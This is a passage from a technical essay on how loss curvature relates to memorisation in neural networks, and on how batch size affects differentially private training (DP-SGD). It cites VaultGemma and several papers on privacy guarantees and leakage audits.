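Some research on memorisation instead keeps the weights fixed and measures input curvature, which is how sharply the loss bends when the input changes. Garg and colleagues found in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples* (2023) that training images with high input curvature were often mislabelled or unusual, and that the curvature scores agreed well with Feldman and Zhang's memorisation scores. Ravikumar and colleagues developed the theory in *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links* (2024).

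The same model can have very different input curvature and weight curvature. Take a model that multiplies its input $x$ by one weight $w$, with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(wx - y)^2$. The curvature of the loss is $w^2$ with respect to the input and $x^2$ with respect to the weight. At $w = 10$ and $x = 0.1$, these are 100 and 0.01.

Input curvature also avoids the rescaling problem, because it depends only on the function the network computes. The models with weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function, so they have the same input curvature, but their Hessians with respect to the weights are very different. A link between input curvature and memorisation is therefore no evidence that models at flat minima in weight space memorise less.

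In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo and colleagues split a model's weights into components and ordered these by the curvature of the average loss with respect to the weights. Removing low-curvature components sharply reduced how much memorised text language models could recite. General logical reasoning largely survived, but arithmetic and the recall of facts got worse.

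At first sight this seems backwards, because memorised examples are associated with sharp curvature. The explanation is that a direction can be very sharp for one example and flat for the average. Suppose a model has 10,000 training examples:

| Direction in the weights | Examples that depend on it | Curvature for each of them | Curvature of the average loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A shared pattern | 5,000 | 10 | 5 |
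| One person's phone number | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1 |

Moving the weights by 0.1 along the phone-number direction raises the loss on that example by 5, enough to erase it from the model, but raises the average loss by only 0.0005. The phone number is in the flattest part of the network when ranked by average curvature, even though its own loss is a hundred times sharper than that of any example using the shared pattern.

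Most sharpness measures in this field use the average loss over a dataset, so a memorised phone number would hardly affect them. A minimum can therefore look flat by these measures and still contain many private details, each in its own direction in weight space. Removing low-curvature components applies a version of the description-length argument, but it removes memorised text by editing the weights rather than by training the model to a flat minimum.

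If private details do sit in flat directions, an attacker who has the weights can look for them there. The attack of Suri and colleagues uses the inverse Hessian, which emphasises flat directions most. For a network with 15 million weights, the full Hessian would have 225 trillion entries, so using the attack on large models requires approximations. Kim's attacks used only the networks' outputs. Running a Hessian-based attack on SAM and SGD networks with the same training loss and test accuracy would show whether SAM also leaves more information in the weights.

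## Differentially private training and the case for very large batches

Differential privacy sets a limit on what an attacker can learn. Small batches and flat minima may reduce memorisation, but they set no such limit. The standard way to achieve differential privacy works best with batches of thousands or even hundreds of thousands of examples, although ordinary training tends to memorise more as batches grow.

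### What the guarantee limits

Differential privacy compares training on a dataset $D$ with training on $D'$, the same dataset with one example added or removed. A training algorithm $A$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible trained models,

$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D') \in S] + \delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy. The $\delta$ allows for rare failures and should be smaller than one over the number of training examples.

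Suppose one training document contains a random nine-digit number. A model that never saw the document would have a one-in-a-billion chance of guessing the number. If $\varepsilon = 2$ and $\delta$ is negligible, training on the document can raise this chance to at most $e^2$, or about 7.4, in a billion. Even with $\varepsilon = 8$, the limit is about 3 in a million.

The protection against membership inference is weaker. If $S$ is the set of models for which the attacker answers "member", the inequality limits the true positive rate to $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the false positive rate. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this limit is 0.74% for $\varepsilon = 2$, but for $\varepsilon = 8$ it exceeds 100% and so rules nothing out. Averaged over all members, the attack advantage could still be as high as $(e^{\varepsilon}-1)/(e^{\varepsilon}+1)$, which is 0.76 for $\varepsilon = 2$. The same limit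 applies to Feldman's memorisation score, because it is also a difference between the probabilities of one outcome with and without an example.

### One update of DP-SGD

The usual training method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. De, Berrada and colleagues (2022), in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, used it in this form:

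1. Draw a random batch of about $B$ examples.
2. Compute the gradient of each example separately.
3. Clip the gradients. Any gradient longer than a set length $C$ shrinks to length $C$ and keeps its direction.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every entry of the sum. The number $\sigma$ is the noise multiplier.
5. Divide by $B$ and update the weights as usual.

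Clipping limits how far one example can shift the sum of gradients, and the noise hides a shift of that size. This argument fails with batch normalisation, because one example can then change the gradients of the others, so privately trained networks have to use something else.

After the division, the noise on each weight has standard deviation $\sigma C/B$. It falls as one over the batch size, whereas the typical error from sampling a batch falls only as one over its square root. With $C = 1$, $\sigma = 1$, 15 million weights and a million training examples:

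| Batch size | Noise per weight | Length of the whole noise vector | Average uses of each example in 10,000 updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.01 | 39 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.39 | 100 |

The average of the clipped gradients is at most about 1 in length, so at a batch size of 100 the noise is at least 39 times longer than the gradient. But the last column shows the drawback of the larger batch, which uses each example 100 times as often. Each use reveals a little more, so the two rows don't offer the same privacy.

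### Batch size at a fixed privacy budget

For a fair comparison, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ have to stay the same. Sander, Stock and Sablayrolles (2022), in *TAN Without a Burn*, give an approximation for $T$ updates on $N$ examples:

$$\varepsilon \approx z^2 + 2z\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}, \qquad z^2 = \frac{(B/N)^2\,T}{2\sigma^2}$$

Training on a million examples for 10,000 updates, with a batch size of 10,000, a noise multiplier of 2.5 and $\delta$ of one in a million, gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 2.2. Keeping the same $\varepsilon$ with a batch size of 20,000 requires doubling the multiplier to 5. The larger batch therefore doesn't reduce the noise per weight, which is 0.00025 in both cases.

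The approximation fails when the noise multiplier $\sigma$ is below about 2. For a batch size of 1,000 it gives a multiplier of 0.25, but $\varepsilon$ rises steeply at such low values, and meaningful privacy requires a multiplier of at least 0.5. The noise per weight is then at least 0.0005, twice as much as with the larger batches.

In *Subsampling is not Magic*, Räisä, Jälkö and Honkela (2024) proved that the required noise multiplier becomes exactly proportional to batch size as the number of updates approaches infinity. In that limit, larger batches reduce only the noise from sampling. Their calculations show that with fewer updates, larger batches also need less added noise per weight.

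These comparisons fix the number of updates. If the number of epochs is fixed instead, training with batches $k$ times larger takes $1/k$ as many updates, and the noise multiplier needs to be only $\sqrt{k}$ times larger for the same privacy guarantee. If the learning rate is also multiplied by $k$, one large-batch update adds as much noise to the weights as $k$ small-batch updates. *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)* (2020) concluded from this argument and from experiments that batch size has little influence on DP-SGD under these conditions.

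De and colleagues nevertheless found that, on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 8$, raising the batch size from 256 to 16,384 improved a 16-layer network's validation accuracy by about 8 points. They retuned the learning rate and noise multiplier for each batch size, and the privacy budget then determined the number of updates. Beyond a certain batch size, the best number of updates stopped falling, so the number of epochs grew in proportion to the batch size. Some of the benefit therefore came from more computation. At a batch size of 4,096, the best run made about 2,500 updates, or roughly 230 epochs.

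The larger batch size also widened the train-test gap. In a 40-layer network, increasing the batch size from 256 to 4,096 raised training accuracy from 67.9% to 73.4% and validation accuracy from 66.3% to 70.0%. The gap, and with it average memorisation, roughly doubled from 1.6 to 3.4 points at the same $\varepsilon$. This is still much smaller than the 36-point gap in Keskar's CIFAR-100 network, though the datasets differ.

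Larger batches don't always require more computation. On ImageNet, Sander, Stock and Sablayrolles doubled the batch size from 16,384 to 32,768 and cut the updates from 72,000 to 18,000, which leaves $z$ unchanged. Accuracy at $\varepsilon = 8$ rose from 36.1% to 39.2%, even though training processed half as many images.

### VaultGemma

In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied how to divide a computing budget between model size, batch size and number of updates. They organised their experiments around the noise-batch ratio, which is $\sigma/B$ when the clipping length is 1. They trained language models with 4.5 million to 778 million weights at 18 ratios, always with batches of 1,024 sequences. They then used privacy accounting to find which other batch sizes and budgets would produce the same ratios.

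Larger batches lowered the ratio, but with diminishing returns unless $\varepsilon$ or the dataset also grew. The best private models were also much smaller than usual. For a budget of $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations, the best size was about 100 million weights, compared with about 10 billion without privacy. Much of the computation that would normally go into a larger model goes into larger batches instead.

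Google used a modified version of these laws to plan VaultGemma, a language model with one billion weights trained privately from the start. Its report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives an average batch of 517,989 sequences of 1,024 tokens, 100,000 updates and a noise multiplier of 0.614. An average batch holds about 530 million tokens, about 30 times the critical batch size that Merrill and colleagues measured for OLMo. With a clipping length of 1, the noise per weight is about 0.0000012, and the noise vector has a length of about 0.04. With batches of 1,000 sequences and the same multiplier, the vector's length would be about 19.

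VaultGemma's privacy guarantee is $\varepsilon \le 2$ and $\delta \le 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$ for each sequence. To test memorisation, Google took about a million training samples, gave the model 50 tokens from each and compared its output with the next 50. It counted exact matches and near matches, in which up to 10% of the text differed. It found no matches of either kind for VaultGemma, but some for every Gemma model trained without differential privacy.

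The test covers ordinary training text, so it provides little evidence about rare secrets. The guarantee is more informative for those, but it treats each copy of a repeated sequence as separate, and some documents could enter the training data up to seven times. With seven copies, the effective $\varepsilon$ can reach 14, and the limit for the nine-digit number rises from 7.5 in a billion to about 0.12%. With ten copies it would be almost 50%, so a phone number that appears on many web pages has little formal protection.

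VaultGemma is also weaker than Gemma 3 of the same size. It answered 11.2% of TriviaQA benchmark questions correctly, against 39.8% for Gemma 3. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), its average factual accuracy on AI topics was 43.2%, against 51.9% for Gemma 3. Privacy may not explain the whole difference, because VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 training recipe. Feldman's theory would predict some loss, since a limit on memorisation makes rare cases harder to learn. De and colleagues cite several studies in which private training reduced accuracy for under-represented groups.

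More recent work still favours large batches. *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?* (2026) compared optimisers on a language model with 30 million weights. At a fixed number of tokens, the best batch size rose from 32–64 without privacy to 1,024–4,096 at $\varepsilon = 8$. This seems to contradict the 2020 argument that batch size hardly matters when the number of epochs is fixed. A likely reason is that the argument assumes plain gradient steps, in which noise from several small updates averages out. Optimisers such as ADAM and Muon rescale each update, so the noise no longer averages out exactly.

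Researchers disagree about whether stricter privacy calls for even larger batches. McKenna and colleagues found a slight trend towards larger batches when the computing budget was fixed and model size could vary. *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning* (2025) found the opposite when adapting pretrained models for a fixed number of epochs.

### Small batches with added noise

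McKenna and colleagues assumed that batch size affects the loss mainly through the noise-batch ratio. This assumption fails on ImageNet. When Sander, Stock and Sablayrolles kept the ratio and the number of updates fixed, ImageNet accuracy fell steadily as the batch size rose from 128 to 16,384, though CIFAR-10 accuracy hardly changed.

In *Implicit Bias in Noisy-SGD*, Sander, Sylvestre and Durmus (2024) tested whether clipping was responsible for the better accuracy of smaller batches. They removed clipping and added noise of 0.0006 per weight, about four times as much as in the earlier ImageNet runs. Across 25 million weights, the noise vector has a norm of about 3, which at a batch size of 128 was larger than the gradient's norm throughout training. Smaller batches still gave better accuracy.

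If small batches helped only by making updates noisier, the large amount of noise added for privacy should have hidden their advantage, so the kind of noise seems to matter. The added noise is equally strong in every direction and never fades, whereas sampling noise lies only in directions that the examples' gradients span and shrinks as the network fits its data. Geiping and colleagues likewise found that simple random noise couldn't replace small batches in full-batch training.

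Without clipping, the large-batch networks may instead have overfitted, since 72,000 updates means about 920 passes through ImageNet at a batch size of 16,384 but only 7 at a batch size of 128. Sander, Sylvestre and Durmus didn't report sharpness either, so their result supports a benefit from sampling noise but not necessarily from flat minima.

They also analysed a simple model with 100 inputs, only five of which mattered. Training on one example at a time came closer to the true solution than full-batch training, and extra noise brought it closer still. However, the extra noise in this analysis fades as the loss falls, and noise that faded in DP-SGD would break the privacy guarantee.

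The advantage of small batches in these experiments doesn't help someone who needs privacy. Keeping the ratio fixed at a batch size of 128 requires a noise multiplier of about 0.02, so the noise in each entry of the sum is only a fiftieth of the clipping length and gives almost no privacy. Sander, Stock and Sablayrolles used such runs to tune their settings with less compute before a single private run at a batch size of 16,384.

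The result complicates the case for large batches. Räisä and colleagues count the reduction in sampling noise as a benefit, but on ImageNet that noise seems to have been useful. Practitioners give it up in private training because small batches would need too much added privacy noise.

### A guarantee and a tendency

The privacy proof for DP-SGD doesn't involve the curvature of the loss. One example can shift the gradient sum by at most the clipping length, and the noise masks that shift, so the same $\varepsilon$ applies even if training ends in a very sharp minimum.

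Flatness can't provide such a guarantee because it is a property of one trained network, whereas differential privacy is a property of the training algorithm. Suppose a deterministic algorithm always finds extremely flat minima, but including a certain patient's record changes one weight in the tenth decimal place. Let $S$ contain only the model trained with that record. The algorithm produces this model with probability 1 if the record is included and 0 if it isn't, so the inequality holds only if $\delta = 1$, which guarantees nothing.

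A guarantee can also be far more pessimistic than the leakage anyone observes. Steinke, Nasr and colleagues (2024), in *The Last Iterate Advantage*, fine-tuned Gemma 2 on conversations and planted examples containing tokens that the rest of the data lacked. They then estimated $\varepsilon$ from how well an attack could detect these examples:

| Batch size | Proven $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ estimated from the attack | Perplexity |
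| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 512 | 26 | 2.0 | 24.8 |
| 1,024 | 14 | 2.1 | 24.2 |
| 2,048 | 8 | 2.1 | 24.3 |

Larger batches made the proven limit on leakage much tighter but did not reduce the leakage measured by the attack. The standard proof assumes that the attacker sees the weights after every update, whereas this attacker saw only the final model. Large batches may therefore help partly by making privacy easier to prove. However, the attack gives only a lower bound on leakage, and a better attack might find more.

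Methods without a privacy guarantee can preserve more of a model's usefulness. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that differential privacy removed most of the benefit of fine-tuning on sensitive records. They instead penalised the model whenever it gave a token much more probability than a second model trained on the other half of the data did. This brought memorisation close to the level of an untrained model with little loss of performance. However, their evidence rests on four memorisation scores, and a new attack could reveal more memorisation, whereas the limit from differential privacy applies to every attack, including future ones.
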